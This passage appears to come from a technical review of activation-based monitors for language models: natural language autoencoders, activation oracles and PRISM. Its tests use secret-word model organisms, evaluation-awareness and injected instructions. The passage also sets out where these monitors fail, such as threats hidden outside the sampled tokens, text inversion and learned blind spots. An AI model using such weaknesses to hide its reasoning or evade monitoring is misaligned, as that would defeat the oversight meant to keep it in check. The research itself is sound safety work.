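Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction does not always make an NLA more useful. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLA became worse at revealing historical periods and the methods behind mathematical answers, even though its reconstruction score kept rising. They suggest that training gradually replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

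A cleaner test of what the activations contribute uses models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Torrielli and colleagues applied existing verbalizers, without retraining them, to 12 of these models on prompts that contained none of the secret words. The descriptions named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

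In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to the verbalizer. This revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in text that was the same for every conversation.

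In secret-word models, the word is the main thing that fine-tuning changed, so it may take up an unusually large share of the activation. A model that learned to hide something during ordinary training might represent it much more weakly.

### Cost and coverage

How useful an NLA is as a monitor also depends on which activations it reads. Writing over 100 tokens to describe each token of a conversation takes far too much computation for live traffic. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions to find out which tokens were worth describing. On three of four datasets, only 1% to 30% of descriptions mentioned the threat. Describing just 5% of the tokens, chosen by a simple rule, could reveal the threat nearly as often as describing all of them. The rule used the structure of the conversation, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the reply. It was learned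 from labeled examples in which the threat appeared in predictable places, so an attacker could try to hide a request elsewhere.

Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged activations before describing them. Wider averages always worsened detection of secret words, which the descriptions mentioned mostly at the start of the reply. They improved detection of passages in which the model had invented a fact, until the average extended beyond the passage. Averaging therefore weakens brief signals and strengthens sustained ones for an NLA, as it does for a probe.

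### Activation oracles

An NLA determines what its description covers, whereas an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer a specific question about an activation, such as whether the monitored model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes training one on many kinds of question and testing it on unfamiliar ones. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers ask an oracle whether the monitored model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, ask again with the two options reversed, and average the results so that the order of the options does not determine the answer.

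A specific question can retrieve a detail that a general description would omit, but it also reveals what kind of answer would sound plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle's answer doesn't indicate how certain the oracle is, and cites tests in which about half the answers were too generic to check.

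An oracle may also answer correctly without detecting anything the monitored model computed. The theorem about exact prompt recovery implies that an activation nearly always determines the text that produced it, so a strong oracle could reconstruct part of the text and work out its answer from that. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. It is a serious concern because much of an oracle's training consists of predicting the tokens near an activation. An oracle can also ignore the activation and answer from its own general knowledge.

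The same paper tested released oracles on three tasks where reconstructing nearby text would not help, and they did little or no better than guessing. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In another, the oracle could not reliably tell whether a model had changed its answer to please the user when the model's written reasoning did not mention the user. As with a failed probe, these results do not show that the information was missing from the activations. Oracles did detect artificial changes to the activations before those changes affected the text.

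Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, gave activation oracles input from more layers and trained them on text the monitored model had written. The oracles became easier to use but only slightly more capable. Specialized training can also make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from secret-word models could develop blind spots for particular concepts.

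Text inversion is a problem when an operator wants to find information that the model does not reveal in the text, because an answer based on reconstructed text cannot supply it. It matters less when the operator wants to know whether a prompt asks for help with an attack. The answer is still correct in that case, though reading the prompt directly would take less compute and be more reliable. To test whether an oracle's answers depend on more than the text, researchers can keep the text fixed and change the model, as in the secret-word tests. They can also run the oracle without any activation to see how well it guesses.

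### PRISM

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained a monitor to list all the instructions a model has received, including any that an attacker has slipped into a document. PRISM reads activations from the last 128 tokens of the model's response and writes a bulleted list. A second language model compares the list with the true instructions. Coverage is the share of true instructions that appear in the list, and the hallucination rate is the share of listed items that are unsupported. The training reward is

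$$r=\text{coverage}-0.4\times\text{hallucination rate}-\text{length penalty}.$$

Missed instructions cost more than invented ones because an auditor can see and check an invented item, while a missed one leaves no trace.

PRISM's average reward was 0.754 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.532 for the best earlier method. This average does not show which kind of error remains. If neither incurs a length penalty, a list that covers 75% of the instructions with no unsupported claims scores 0.75, and so does a list that covers 95% but has unsupported claims in half its items. An operator looking for hidden instructions would probably prefer the second list, while one who planned to block responses automatically would prefer the first.

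PRISM never receives activations from the prompt's own tokens, so it cannot copy the words at those positions. But attention carries information from the prompt into the response, and the true lists of instructions come from the prompt. A monitor that reconstructed the prompt perfectly and listed its instructions would get a perfect score, even if the model had ignored half of them. Gressel and colleagues therefore describe their work as a first step toward finding the instructions that actually guide a response. A more direct test would give a model two conflicting instructions and check whether PRISM can identify the one it followed, with a text monitor reading the same response for comparison.
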